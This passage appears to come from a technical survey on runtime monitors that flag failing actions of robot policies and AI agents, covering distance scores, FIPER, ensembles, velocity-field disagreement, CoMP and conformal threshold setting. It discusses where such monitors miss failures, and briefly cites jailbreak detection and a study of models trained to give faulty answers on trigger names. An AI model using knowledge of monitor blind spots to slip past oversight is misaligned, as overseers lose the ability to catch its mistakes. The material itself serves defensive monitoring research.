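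With the allowed error rate set at 1%, the monitor failed to produce a single label for 3.5% of traffic-sign images using nearest neighbours, 4.8% using averages and 7.1% using output confidence. Replacing the neighbours with averages therefore lost little on traffic signs. It lost much more on a second dataset, where a network chose among four movements for a wall-following robot. There the monitor failed to produce a single label for 63% of inputs using nearest neighbours and 94% using averages, probably because one average per movement was a poor summary of the many situations in which the robot turns or drives forward.

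### FIPER on five robot tasks

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, compared several of these scores on robots that sorted blocks, stacked blocks, pushed a T-shaped object, folded a rope into a pretzel and pushed a chair. The first three tasks were simulated, and the last two used real robots. The researchers caused failures by changing things such as the block size or the chair's starting position. They fitted the detectors and set their thresholds on 50 successful runs of each simulated task and 10 of each real-robot task.

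Their own method, FIPER, combines random network distillation with action-chunk entropy, a measure of how much the robot's possible plans disagree. The policy generates a batch of action chunks for the same observation. For each future step i, FIPER divides space into boxes and computes the share pᵢ꜀ of the sampled positions that fall in each box c. The score is

−Σᵢ Σ꜀ pᵢ꜀ log₂ pᵢ꜀

Entropy suits robots that can do a task in more than one way. Suppose half of 32 sampled plans go 10 cm left around an obstacle and half go 10 cm right. Both routes are clear, but the variance is large (100 cm²). The entropy is only 1 bit. If the plans instead spread evenly across eight neighbouring boxes, each 1 cm wide, the variance is only about 5 cm², but the entropy is 3 bits. The robot has no definite plan in the second case, which is more uncertain by entropy.

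FIPER adds up each score over a window of recent steps, so one strange camera frame doesn't trigger an alarm. It flags a run only when both totals are above their thresholds. The results below are averages over the five tasks. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two columns after it, so guessing gives 0.50. Detection time is the share of the maximum run length that had passed when the detector correctly flagged a failure.

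| Score | Balanced accuracy | Failures caught | Successful runs passed | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster distance | 0.61 | 99% | 24% | 0.09 |
| logpZO | 0.69 | 55% | 84% | 0.35 |
| Random network distillation | 0.67 | 89% | 45% | 0.18 |
| Action-chunk entropy | 0.74 | 92% | 56% | 0.25 |
| Distillation and entropy (FIPER) | 0.78 | 92% | 65% | 0.30 |

Cluster distance was fast, but it caught nearly every failure only because it flagged nearly everything. On the chair task, it flagged every run at the start. The figures for all five methods are probably somewhat optimistic, because Römer and colleagues chose each method's window length and threshold type based on its performance on the test runs.

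The benefit of combining the two signals is also less certain than it looks from the averages, because about four fifths of the average gain comes from the chair task, which had only 20 test runs. On that task, FIPER raised balanced accuracy to 0.96, from 0.80 with entropy alone. The gain was 0.03 on the rope task and at most 0.01 on the three simulated tasks.

Requiring both signals still makes sense because it reduces false alarms. Suppose each score falsely flags 40 of 100 successful runs. If the false alarms are independent, both scores flag 16 of those runs, while at least one flags 64. However, requiring both also misses more failures. If each score independently catches 90 of 100 failures, both catch only 81.

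With the thresholds that worked best for FIPER, requiring both signals caught 91% of failures and passed 65% of successful runs. Accepting either signal caught every failure but passed only 5% of successful runs. Römer and colleagues suggest accepting either signal, with a stricter threshold, where a failure could injure someone. This caught 93% of failures and passed 43% of successful runs.

### Unfamiliar situations are often safe

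A pure novelty score is limited as a failure detector because a capable policy can succeed in unfamiliar situations. In FIPER's sorting task, the robot succeeded in 89% of 100 runs under familiar conditions and 57% of 300 runs under changed ones. A perfect novelty detector would flag only the 300 changed runs. It would catch 129 of the 140 failures but also flag 171 of the 260 successes, for a balanced accuracy of 0.63. The same calculation gives 0.59 for stacking and 0.56 for pushing the T-shaped object.

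Real distance scores can do better than this imaginary detector. For example, cluster distance reached 0.75 on stacking. Larger changes may produce both larger distances and more failures. A robot that fumbles a block also ends up in a situation absent from its successful runs, so the score is then detecting a failure that has already begun.

Xu and colleagues found the same problem on real robots. A towel-folding robot still succeeded in 58% of 50 runs when they gave it a crumpled towel and put an unfamiliar spatula nearby. In another task, a robot trained with white and grey towels wiped up a spill with a green one in 76% of runs. With thresholds set under the original conditions, most of their scores raised many more false alarms in the changed scenes, and some flagged nearly every successful run. Xu and colleagues argue that many of those successes were slow or jerky and perhaps should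 count as failures. That may be reasonable for a robot that works near people, but not for an operator who only needs the table clean. Setting new thresholds for each changed scene helped, but it required successful runs in that scene.

The assumption also fails in the other direction, because a dangerous situation can consist entirely of familiar parts. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of a self-driving car behind a truck carrying traffic lights. The car has seen many trucks and traffic lights, so a distance score based on appearance may stay low. A language model that reasoned about the scene was better at recognising such cases.

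The main argument for distance scores is that they can be set up before anyone has seen a failure. The real-robot test of SAFE, the probe-based detector, used 390 recorded failures, while FIPER needed only 10 successful runs for each real task. Distance scores can also give earlier warnings. In FIPER's tests, random network distillation raised correct alarms after 18% of the maximum run length on average, compared with 42% for STAC, which checks whether successive plans agree. Random network distillation was earlier partly because it flagged too many runs, including more than half of the successful ones.

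Distance scores can come close to probes on familiar tasks when they have examples of failure. *SAFE* subtracted the distance to saved failures from the distance to saved successes. On tasks included in the training data, the best version had an average AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.82 for the better of the two probes. Distance scores did worse on new tasks. The average for Mahalanobis distance fell from 0.80 to 0.67, and in one simulator it fell from 0.88 to 0.53, close to guessing.

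### Distance scores on large robot models

Seligmann and colleagues show that a distance score can be fast enough for large vision-language-action models. They compute a separate average and covariance for each position in the action chunk, because predicting a movement far ahead may produce different activations from predicting the next one. The score is the largest squared Mahalanobis distance over all positions. These models generate actions from random noise, so the researchers always use the same noise for the score to keep it from varying when the scene stays the same.

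A second signal compares successive plans. If a robot plans 16 movements and carries out eight before planning again, the eight remaining movements overlap with the first eight of the new plan. A persistent mismatch suggests that the robot has no stable plan. The comparison needs one plan, or action chunk, per decision, whereas action-chunk entropy needs many. Seligmann and colleagues used 32 samples for entropy and tested it on recordings because it was too slow to run live.

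On an Nvidia RTX 5090, computing both signals increased the time per decision from 77 to 78 milliseconds for a model with 3.6 billion parameters and from 136 to 139 milliseconds for one with 0.9 billion. Preparation took about an hour to extract activations from the training data for one task and three minutes to compute the averages and covariances. The operator would have to repeat both steps after retraining the model. On the same activations, random network distillation and logpZO did no better on average than Mahalanobis distance and needed additional training.

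The distance score was usually less accurate than the comparison of plans. In simulation, its area under the precision-recall curve (1 is perfect) was 0.87 for the smaller model and 0.64 for the larger one, compared with 0.96 and 0.75 for comparing plans. However, the distance score gave earlier warnings on the smaller model, and it was better at detecting robots that kept repeating a failed movement. Seligmann and colleagues therefore raise an alarm if either signal crosses its threshold, whereas FIPER requires both of its signals to do so. Neither the distance score nor the comparison of plans is likely to detect a robot that confidently stops or smoothly carries out the wrong instruction.

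Some systems use the distance directly as a gate. *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (2026) describes a controller that uses Mahalanobis distance to choose between a policy trained by reinforcement learning and a different type of controller.

### Thin evidence for language-model agents

There is much less evidence that distance scores can detect an agent's mistaken tool calls. The closest broad test, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), used question answering. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to answer correctly when the prompt contained certain names and to use a faulty rule when it contained others. They fitted detectors to activations from easy questions with names that called for correct answers, then tested the detectors on harder questions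 with new names of both kinds.

The detectors did better than chance on average, but none worked across all models and tasks. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, average AUROC was below 0.8 on every dataset except arithmetic, and often close to 0.5. The type of distance made little difference, as scores from Mahalanobis distance and from a nearest-neighbour method had a correlation of 0.97, so a task that was hard for one was usually hard for the other. Detection looked easier in an earlier version of the test that used only two names, probably because the detectors were responding to the names rather than the faulty reasoning.

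Other recent work uses distances to detect attacks. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how the activations change from each layer to the next at the end of the prompt. It compares these changes with their usual averages and standard deviations, so it stores only two numbers per dimension and layer. *TrajGuard* (2026) is meant to stop jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It compresses the activations and tracks their distance from harmless and malicious examples while the model writes, so it needs examples of both.

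Detectors built for agents mostly use signals other than these scores. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) reviews systems based on templates of normal behaviour, fixed rules, attention patterns and trained classifiers. *TrajAD* (2026) trains a model on labelled examples to find the step where an agent went wrong.

Tool calls may also be a poor fit for distance scores. Each agent prompt contains a different mix of files, messages and earlier commands, so harmless steps can look new. But deleting `test-2` when the user meant `test-1` may produce activations very similar to those of a correct deletion. An operator could fit a distance score using only successful calls, but would still need labelled mistakes to test whether it catches any.

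## Ensembles and cheaper ways to measure disagreement

In an ensemble, several models learn the same task separately, and the gate measures how far apart their proposed actions are. This gives more direct evidence of whether the training data determined the right action than a distance score does, since a distance score only measures how unfamiliar an input looks.

Many different functions fit the same training data, and a network's random starting weights and the order of its examples determine which one it learns. Suppose the data consist of the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The line y = x fits them exactly, and so do the curves

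y = x + 0.1·x(x − 1)(x − 2) and y = x − 0.1·x(x − 1)(x − 2)

because the added term is zero at all three points. At x = 1.5 the three functions predict 1.50, 1.46 and 1.54. At x = 5 they predict 5, 11 and −1. Training forces the functions together near the data and leaves them free elsewhere.

Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) likewise write in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* that robot policies disagree where the demonstrations weakly constrain their behaviour. They also note that separately trained networks often converge to similar functions, in which case the ensemble understates uncertainty. If the training data contain a consistent mistake, all the members will probably learn it and agree.

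In this invented example, three models each output a proposed gripper movement, in centimetres sideways and forward. Their disagreement is the sum of the variances in the two directions.

| Scene | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Variance sideways | Variance forward | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | (4.0, 1.0) | (4.2, 0.9) | (3.8, 1.1) | 0.027 | 0.007 | 0.03 |
| Unfamiliar | (4.0, 1.0) | (1.0, 3.0) | (−2.0, 2.0) | 6.00 | 0.67 | 6.67 |

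Model 1 outputs the same movement in both scenes, so its output alone can't be used to detect that one of them is unfamiliar. The disagreement between the models is 200 times larger in the unfamiliar scene.

For a choice between commands, we can measure disagreement with the entropy formula given earlier. If three models assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 to deleting volume A, the average is 0.6, which has an entropy of 0.97 bits. The entropies of the individual models' predictions average 0.77 bits, so disagreement accounts for the remaining 0.20 bits.

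### Substitutes for separately trained models

A deep ensemble consists of separately trained networks, so an ensemble of N networks needs N times the storage of a single network and N times the compute to train and run. Each substitute avoids some of this extra compute or storage.

| Method | Extra training | Extra storage | Work at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble, M models | M − 1 more models | M − 1 more models | M runs |
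| Dropout, K passes | none, if the model trained with dropout | none | K runs |
| Shared backbone, M heads | M − 1 more heads | M − 1 more heads | one backbone run, M head runs |
| Weight perturbation, K versions | none | random seeds or small matrices | K runs |
| Last-layer Laplace | none, but one pass over training examples | about 1 to 200 MB in the tests below | small for a one-pass model, large for one that works in steps |

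**Dropout** switches off a random share of a network's units during training. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this at run time. It needs no second model, but its repeated passes through the network made it the slowest method in netidee's test of object detectors. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, write that it doesn't suit robot models trained without dropout. Such a model never learned to work with missing units, so switching them off may break it.

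**A shared backbone** keeps one copy of the large early part of the network and duplicates only the part that produces the output. SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, has about 460 million parameters in its backbone and 97 million in its action expert, the part that produces movements. Adding a second action expert would increase storage by only 17%.

The closest test of this idea had discouraging results. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) compared SmolVLA with a second version made by adding random noise to its weights. With noise in the action expert alone, the check added only 8% to the running time, but its balanced accuracy was at most 0.62, where guessing gives 0.50. With noise in the backbone too, balanced accuracy reached 0.68. A separately trained action expert might do better than a noisy copy,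 but if the backbone fails to detect an unfamiliar object, every action expert that depends on it will miss the object too.

**Weight perturbation** is the general name for this use of noise. Lee and Har reduce its storage by building the change to each weight matrix W from two thin random matrices A and B:

W′ = W + (σ / √d) · A Bᵀ

d is the length of the layer's input vector, and σ sets the strength. A and B each have 64 columns. For a matrix with 2,048 rows and columns, they hold 262,000 numbers in total, whereas storing a separate change for every weight would take 4.2 million. Lee and Har ran the original model π0.5 and four altered versions from the same starting noise, so that any difference in the actions came from the weights.

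The score had the highest average AUROC of the five methods in the simulated tests. When the researchers moved the objects, its AUROC was 0.96 on one set of tasks, compared with 0.94 for sampling several actions from the unaltered model. On a harder set, it was 0.64, compared with 0.48 for sampling. The method avoids all the extra training and most of the extra storage, but every decision still requires running five versions of the model.

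Those repeated runs would take a lot of computation for a language-model agent, because versions with different weights can't share the stored results for a long prompt.

**The Laplace approximation** estimates how far the weights can move before the model fits its training data noticeably worse. It describes the plausible weights as a Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions) centred on the trained values, narrow in directions where the error rises steeply and wide where it hardly changes. The full calculation is too large for a big network, so engineers usually restrict it to the final layer.

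If the final layer is linear and training minimises squared error, the variance of an output is

φᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ φ

where φ is the vector that enters the final layer, G adds up φφᵀ over the training examples, and λ is a constant that limits the variance where there are no data. Suppose 99 training examples all have φ = (1, 0), and λ = 1. A new input with φ = (1, 0) has a variance of 1/100. One with φ = (0, 1) has a variance of 1, because no example constrained the second weight.

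Fitting the Gaussian isn't always faster than preparing a second policy. *Coherent Moment Propagation* (Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.8 hours on an Nvidia A100 to fit the Gaussian for SmolVLA, and 6.5 hours to train a second policy. Römer and colleagues needed about five hours per fit on an RTX 4090, but only 30 minutes to update an existing second policy with new demonstrations. The two groups also fitted the Gaussian to different training examples, so their results don't contradict each other. The storage saving is clearer, as Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues stored 0.95 MB for the standard version, compared with 1.2 GB for another policy.

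A final layer can also lack the information needed to reveal a problem. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues gave π0.5 increasingly vague instructions for ten simulated tabletop tasks, ending with requests such as "Put the fruit in the bowl". The uncertainty scores barely changed. They then added the backbone's summaries of the images and instruction to the final layer's input, with the weights on these summaries set to zero so that the robot's actions stayed the same. With this addition, six of the seven scores rose as the instructions became vaguer. For SmolVLA, it increased storage from 0.95 MB to 75 MB.

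### Velocity-field disagreement

SmolVLA and π0.5 use flow matching, which generates an action chunk in steps. The policy starts from random noise x₀ and repeats

xₛ₊δ = xₛ + δ · v(xₛ, s)

where s runs from 0 to 1, the step size δ is 0.1, and the network v predicts a velocity, the direction and speed at which to change the unfinished actions. Different starting noise can lead one policy to different but equally good actions, so comparing finished actions mixes this variety with real disagreement. Römer and colleagues, whose lead author also worked on FIPER, compare two policies' velocities at the same unfinished actions instead.

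For ideal velocity fields u₁ and u₂, they prove that

KL = ∫₀¹ s/(1 − s) · E‖u₁(xₛ) − u₂(xₛ)‖² ds

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, and E is the average over the first policy's unfinished actions. Trained networks only approximate the ideal fields. The gate runs the first policy as usual, evaluates the second policy at a few of the same points, and adds up the weighted squared differences between their outputs.

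The runtime version uses s = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, with weights of 0.25, 0.67, 1.5 and 4. If the velocities differ equally at all four points, s = 0.8 contributes 62% of the score, which helps explain why checking only that point loses little accuracy.

Römer and colleagues tested the score on a robot arm that placed a bowl on a plate, stacked bowls and put a Lego brick in a drawer, with unfamiliar objects in the background. SmolVLA succeeded in 85 of 152 runs. They set the thresholds on ten successful runs per task and measured the time on an Nvidia RTX 5090.

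| Models compared | Points checked | Action chunks | Balanced accuracy | Added time | Total time relative to the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four trained policies | 4 | 8 | 0.78 | 251 ms | 2.48 times |
| Two trained policies | 4 | 8 | 0.73 | 89 ms | 1.53 times |
| Two trained policies | 1 | 8 | 0.72 | 49 ms | 1.29 times |
| Two trained policies | 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 32 ms | 1.19 times |
| Policy and a noisy copy | 1 | 1 | 0.68 | 29 ms | 1.17 times |

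In the first row, 251 ms is 1.48 times the policy's own time, so the policy alone takes 251 / 1.48, or about 170 ms. The other rows give nearly the same answer, and it matches the paper's direct measurement.

Adding a second policy takes 89 ms. The second policy needs about 25 ms to process the images and instruction, then 14 ms for each of four velocity checks on eight chunks, which comes to 81 ms. The other 8 ms is probably the extra time the first policy needs to generate eight chunks instead of one. Three additional policies need 243 ms, and the same 8 ms brings the total to 251 ms.

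These delays are tolerable for this robot because it carries out 15 movements from each chunk at 15 per second, so it needs a new decision once a second. Even the four-policy version takes 421 ms in total. But if the arm had to stand still during the calculation, the two-policy version would add 89 ms to every second of movement.

The accuracy differences are less certain than the times. The test contained only 67 failures, so a gap of two or three points between versions could easily be due to chance. The researchers also tried many noise levels for the perturbed copy and seem to have chosen the one that was most accurate on these same runs, which would make 0.68 an overestimate.

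On average across the real robot and two simulated settings, the two-policy score correctly passed 81% of successful runs, while the novelty scores logpZO and random network distillation passed 58% and 54%. This supports using disagreement to avoid stopping a robot that is succeeding in an unfamiliar scene. But the two-policy score caught only about 63% of failures, while each novelty score caught about 70%.

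Disagreement's advantage was also small on the real robot, where its balanced accuracy was 0.73 and logpZO's was 0.70. Its correct alarms came after 51% of the maximum run length on average, compared with 14% for logpZO, and it caught only 30% of the failures in the drawer task. Disagreement might still suit an operator who mainly wants to avoid interruptions, but novelty might be better when a run needs to be stopped early.

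A gate may not need the second policy. Keller and colleagues computed a Gaussian-process variance from one SmolVLA's activations, using at most about 10,000 saved observations from its demonstrations. The variance ranked ten long simulated household tasks by failure rate about as well as two-policy scores, including velocity-field disagreement. Scoring was up to 50 times faster, and setup was up to 44 times faster.

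Keller and colleagues caution that results in this comparison mainly reflect how well an estimator identifies tasks with few demonstrations, so it is a weak test of whether the estimator can predict which attempts at the same task will fail. They therefore also changed the camera view, the instruction or the robot's starting state within a task. The single-policy scores detected most of these changes at least as well as the ensembles did.

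### How BayesDiff loses uncertainty

A last-layer Laplace approximation also avoids the need for a second policy, but the uncertainty has to pass through every step that generates an action. BayesDiff, an earlier method for models that generate output in steps, tracks the mean and variance of the unfinished output. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues prove that the variance it tracks shrinks toward zero as the number of steps grows.

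Suppose the trained weights might make every velocity wrong by an amount e, where e has a variance of 1 across the plausible weights. Generation takes T steps of size 1/T. The weights stay the same throughout, so each step adds an error of e/T. These errors add up to e, and the finished action has a variance of 1.

BayesDiff treats the error at each step as independent of the earlier ones, as if the policy drew new weights every time. With T steps, each step then adds a variance of 1/T², for a total of 1/T, which is 0.1 with ten steps and 0.02 with fifty. Taking more, smaller steps follows the policy's velocity field more accurately, but it also shrinks BayesDiff's uncertainty estimate toward zero.

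Coherent Moment Propagation (CoMP) fixes this by also tracking C, the covariance between the unfinished action and the weights. In the simple example, where the weights have variance 1, each step updates the action's variance P and then C:

P ← P + 2C/T + 1/T²

C ← C + 1/T

The first of two steps gives P = 0.25 and C = 0.5. The second gives P = 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1, the correct answer. Without the middle term, P would end at 0.5.

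A gate works just as well with a score that is always too small by the same factor, because its threshold is set on that same score. But BayesDiff also ranks observations in the wrong order. For three simulated robot tasks, Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues used a reference ensemble of 6,000 weight draws to identify the most and least uncertain observations. BayesDiff put at most 40% of these in the right group, compared with 77% to 93% for the two versions of CoMP.

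The better version of CoMP detected failures with a balanced accuracy of 0.79 on nine tasks with π0.5. BayesDiff reached 0.66 with the same enlarged final layer as CoMP. On three other tasks, CoMP reached 0.77, but ensembles of two trained policies reached 0.83. CoMP is therefore most useful when training a second policy is impractical.

It is also slow. The better version tracks the variance by sending many slightly different copies of the unfinished actions through the action expert. SmolVLA's chunk has 50 movements of seven numbers each, or 350 numbers, so the method needs 2 × 350 + 1 = 701 copies at each of ten steps. The table below lists seconds per decision on one A100. The first five rows are other methods adapted to draw or describe plausible final-layer weights.

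| Method | π0.5 | SmolVLA |
|---|---|---|
| DEUA (compares velocities after adding a little noise to the finished chunk) | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| DECU (compares velocities just before the chunk is finished) | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| BayesDiff | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| GU (compares finished chunks) | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Velocity-field disagreement | 1.80 | 1.11 |
| CoMP, using many copies | 1.85 | 3.38 |
| CoMP, using derivatives | 2.13 | 10.98 |

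Every method took at least half a second, and Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues call real-time uncertainty estimation for robot policies an open problem.

### Why the two sets of timings differ

That conclusion seems to conflict with the 32 to 89 ms that Römer and colleagues measured for two trained policies. Both papers timed velocity-field disagreement on SmolVLA, but with very different settings.

| | Römer, default | Römer, fastest with two policies | Saavedra-Ruiz |
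|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics processor | RTX 5090 | RTX 5090 | A100 |
| Movements per chunk | 30 | 30 | 50 |
| Action chunks | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Points checked | 4 | 1 | 11 |
| Alternative weights | 1 trained policy | 1 trained policy | 16 draws of the final layer |
| Velocity comparisons | 32 | 1 | 1,408 |
| Time per decision, including the policy | 259 ms | 202 ms | 1,110 ms |

The last row accounts for a difference in what the reported times include. Römer and colleagues give the time added to the policy's 170 ms, while the times from Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues probably include generating the action, since DEUA, for example, can't start until it has a finished chunk.

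The comparison counts exaggerate the difference in work, because the 16 draws share everything before the final layer, and software can compute the earlier layers once and reuse their output for all 16. The 11 points and eight chunks still take time.

DEUA's timing helps separate the effect of these settings from that of the hardware and software. DEUA does little more than generate one chunk, yet it took 540 ms on the A100. Most of that is probably SmolVLA's own running time, about three times the 170 ms on the RTX 5090. The longer chunk may explain a little of the difference. DEUA was slightly faster on π0.5, which has roughly six times as much weight data as SmolVLA, so neither arithmetic nor reading the weights can be the main cause of the delay. A more likely cause is software that starts thousands of small operations one after another.

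Subtracting DEUA's 540 ms from the 1,110 ms for velocity-field disagreement leaves 570 ms for the 11 points, so checking one point would have added roughly 50 ms even on the A100. The half-second minimum therefore seems to come from the time that setup took to generate any action. A slow robot can already run a light disagreement check, but running a method as thorough as CoMP at that speed remains an unsolved problem.

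For π0.5, the disagreement score took 1.80 seconds even with five chunks instead of eight, so a larger policy takes longer once the number of evaluations grows. An operator choosing between these methods should time the policy alone and then with the estimator, on the same machine and with the same number of chunks.

### Running the second model only near the threshold

An early-exit cascade saves time by running the other members of an ensemble only when they might change the decision. *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation* (Xia and Bouganis, 2023) proposed running them only for inputs whose first score falls within a window around the gate's threshold.

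Suppose the threshold is 0.10 and the window runs from 0.06 to 0.16. The gate lets an action that scores 0.02 run at once and stops one that scores 0.30. It sends an action that scores 0.08 to the second model and uses the combined score. Earlier cascades sent every uncertain input to the next model. That wastes computation for a gate, because when the first score is far above the threshold, the second model rarely brings the combined score below it.

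Xia and Bouganis tested the idea on image classification with ResNet-50 networks. They set the window to include the 10% of images just below the threshold and the 10% just above it, so about a fifth of the images needed the second network. The table shows the share of images each system could classify automatically with a 5% error rate on those images. The delay is the average per image on an Intel server processor.

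| System | Automation rate | Multiply-add operations | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 54.2% | 4.09 billion | 39.7 ms |
| Two networks, always | 57.5% | 8.18 billion | 84.2 ms |
| Two networks, window | 57.0% | 4.91 billion | 50.6 ms |
| Packed Ensemble, four subnetworks | 53.7% | 9.29 billion | 67.6 ms |

The cascade kept 85% of the ensemble's improvement while using 20% more computation than one network. The Packed Ensemble, which fits several small networks inside one larger one, did slightly worse than the single network. Xia and Bouganis suspect that, on this task, ResNet-50 has too little spare capacity to divide among four subnetworks.

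A cascade reduces the average delay but not the longest one, and both models have to stay in memory. It also needs a score from the first model alone, which velocity-field disagreement can't provide because computing it requires running a second set of weights. A robot could use a distance score first. If that sent a fifth of decisions to the two-policy check, the average added time would fall from 89 ms to about 18 ms plus the time to compute the distance score, but the doubtful decisions would still be delayed by the full 89 ms.

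A cascade can lose its speed advantage when its inputs change. When Xia and Bouganis added unfamiliar kinds of images, more scores fell inside the window in some tests, which slowed the cascade. They restored its speed by recalculating the window from the new images' scores, which required no labels. A cascade can still miss a confident mistake that the full ensemble might have caught, because it doesn't run the second model on that input.

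## Setting the threshold with conformal prediction

An operator could set a gate's threshold by looking at past actions and picking a value that gives a tolerable number of flags. Split conformal prediction does almost the same thing, but it picks the value so that the expected false alarm rate on new actions has a known limit. It works with any of the scores described so far. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the general method. For a gate that should flag at most a share α of good actions, it takes four steps:

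1. Collect n good actions that played no part in training the model or the estimator.
2. Score each one and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Take the score ranked k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
4. Flag any new action that scores higher.

Suppose n = 20 and α = 0.1. Then 21 × 0.9 = 18.9, so k = 19 and the threshold is the second-highest score. If the three highest scores are 0.21, 0.26 and 0.41, the gate flags anything above 0.26. It would stop the database deletion from the opening example, which scored 0.30.

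The proof's only assumption is that the calibration actions and the new good action are exchangeable, meaning that every order of their n + 1 scores is equally likely. Independent draws from the same source satisfy this. Ignoring ties, the new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. It is no higher than the kth calibration score exactly when its rank is k or less, which has probability k/(n + 1). Since k is at least (n + 1)(1 − α), this probability is at least 1 − α. The gate therefore flags a new good action with probability at most α, and ties can only make flags rarer.

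With 20 calibration actions, the probability of passing is 19/21, or 90.5%. The proof doesn't depend on how the estimator works or on the shape of the score distribution.

### How much calibration data a threshold needs

The 90.5% is an average over many possible calibration sets, but an operator usually has only one. If its 20 actions have unusually low scores, the threshold will be too low and the gate will raise too many false alarms. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) shows that the share of good actions that pass follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution across calibration sets. For n = 20, its standard deviation is 6.3 percentage points, and about 7% of calibration sets would give a false alarm rate above 20%, twice the target.

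The table applies this formula to a 10% target.

| Good calibration cases | Rank used | Average false alarm rate | Standard deviation, in points | Strictest possible limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 10.0% | 9.0 | 10% |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1% | 8.3 | 9.1% |
| 20 | 19 | 9.5% | 6.3 | 4.8% |
| 50 | 46 | 9.8% | 4.1 | 2.0% |
| 100 | 91 | 9.9% | 3.0 | 1.0% |
| 400 | 361 | 10.0% | 1.5 | 0.25% |
| 1,000 | 901 | 10.0% | 0.9 | 0.1% |

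The last column follows from step 3. The rank k can't exceed n, so n must be at least 1/α − 1, which is 9 cases for a 10% limit and 99 for a 1% limit. With fewer cases there is no finite threshold, so a gate that followed the procedure strictly would never flag anything.

*Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024) suggests 1,000 calibration cases as a rule of thumb for a 10% target, because about 96% of calibration sets of that size give coverage between 88% and 92%. Robot studies have far fewer cases. Römer and colleagues had only 10 successful runs for each real-robot task when they tested the failure predictor FIPER. With 10 runs, the threshold is the highest of the 10 scores, and about one calibration set in ten gives a false alarm rate above 20%.

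Römer and colleagues also averaged their results over ten target false alarm rates, from 10% down to 1%. Ten runs are enough only for the 10% target, even with the simplest type of threshold. The 50 runs they used in simulation are enough for every target except 1%. They trained the novelty detector on the same runs they used to set its threshold, which breaks the assumption behind the bound. They report that this worked well in practice, but a detector usually gives lower scores to runs it was trained on, so the threshold may be too low for new runs.

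Large agent systems need strict limits on false alarms. In the earlier budget example, three reviewers could handle a false alarm rate of 0.135% on a million actions a day. Calibrating to that limit takes at least 740 good actions, and with exactly 740, one calibration set in twenty would give a rate above 0.4%, three times what the reviewers can handle. An operator can use the Beta formula to decide in advance how many cases to collect, as *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024) proposes for robot controllers.

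### One threshold for a whole run

A gate checks every step of a run, so it has many chances to raise a false alarm. The steps also aren't exchangeable. Lin and colleagues note that each step depends on the earlier ones, and that the agent's decisions change the situations it meets later.

Treating each complete run as a single calibration case solves both problems. The operator records the highest score in each of n successful runs and applies the four steps to those n numbers. A new run triggers at least one alarm if and only if its highest score exceeds the threshold, so the chance that a successful run triggers a false alarm is at most α. This guarantee requires the runs to be exchangeable, but scores within a run can depend on one another in any way.

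A constant threshold can be insensitive early in a run if scores normally rise as the run goes on. FIPER also has a version with a band that changes over time:

1. Use one part of the successful runs to compute the average score μ(t) at each step t.
2. For each remaining run, with scores η(t), find the largest deviation from that average: R = max |η(t) − μ(t)| / s(t). The function s(t) controls how wide the band is at each step.
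3. Sort the R values and pick one, q, by the conformal rule.
4. Flag a new run as soon as its score exceeds μ(t) + q·s(t).

Suppose successful runs score 1, 3 and 5 on average at three successive steps, s(t) is 1 throughout, and q is 1.5. The thresholds are then 2.5, 4.5 and 6.5. A new run that scores 4 at the first step triggers an alarm, whereas a constant threshold of 6.5 would let it continue. The proof still works because each run still contributes a single number. However, splitting the data leaves fewer runs for calibration. If 10 runs are split evenly, only five determine q, and the strictest possible limit is 17%.

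A third option is to set a separate threshold at each step, based on the scores at that step alone. This doesn't bound false alarms over the whole run, because every step adds another chance of a false alarm.

The table shows how the three types of threshold performed in FIPER, averaged over its five robot tasks.

| Threshold | Failures caught | Successful runs passed | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
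| Conformal band | 72% | 84% | 0.47 |
| Conformal constant | 59% | 87% | 0.45 |
| Separate at each step | 91% | 65% | 0.30 |

The separate thresholds gave the earliest warnings. FIPER's main results use them and so have no guarantee. The two conformal versions passed less than 94.5% of successful runs, the average target. Most test runs took place under changed conditions, where the bound doesn't apply.

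### Calibrating on successes or on failures

The chance that the detector flags a new successful run from the calibration conditions is at most α (Proposition 1 in the FIPER paper). The bound still holds under FIPER's rule that both signals must exceed their thresholds, because every joint alarm is also an alarm from each signal. If either signal alone could raise an alarm, the bound would double to 2α.

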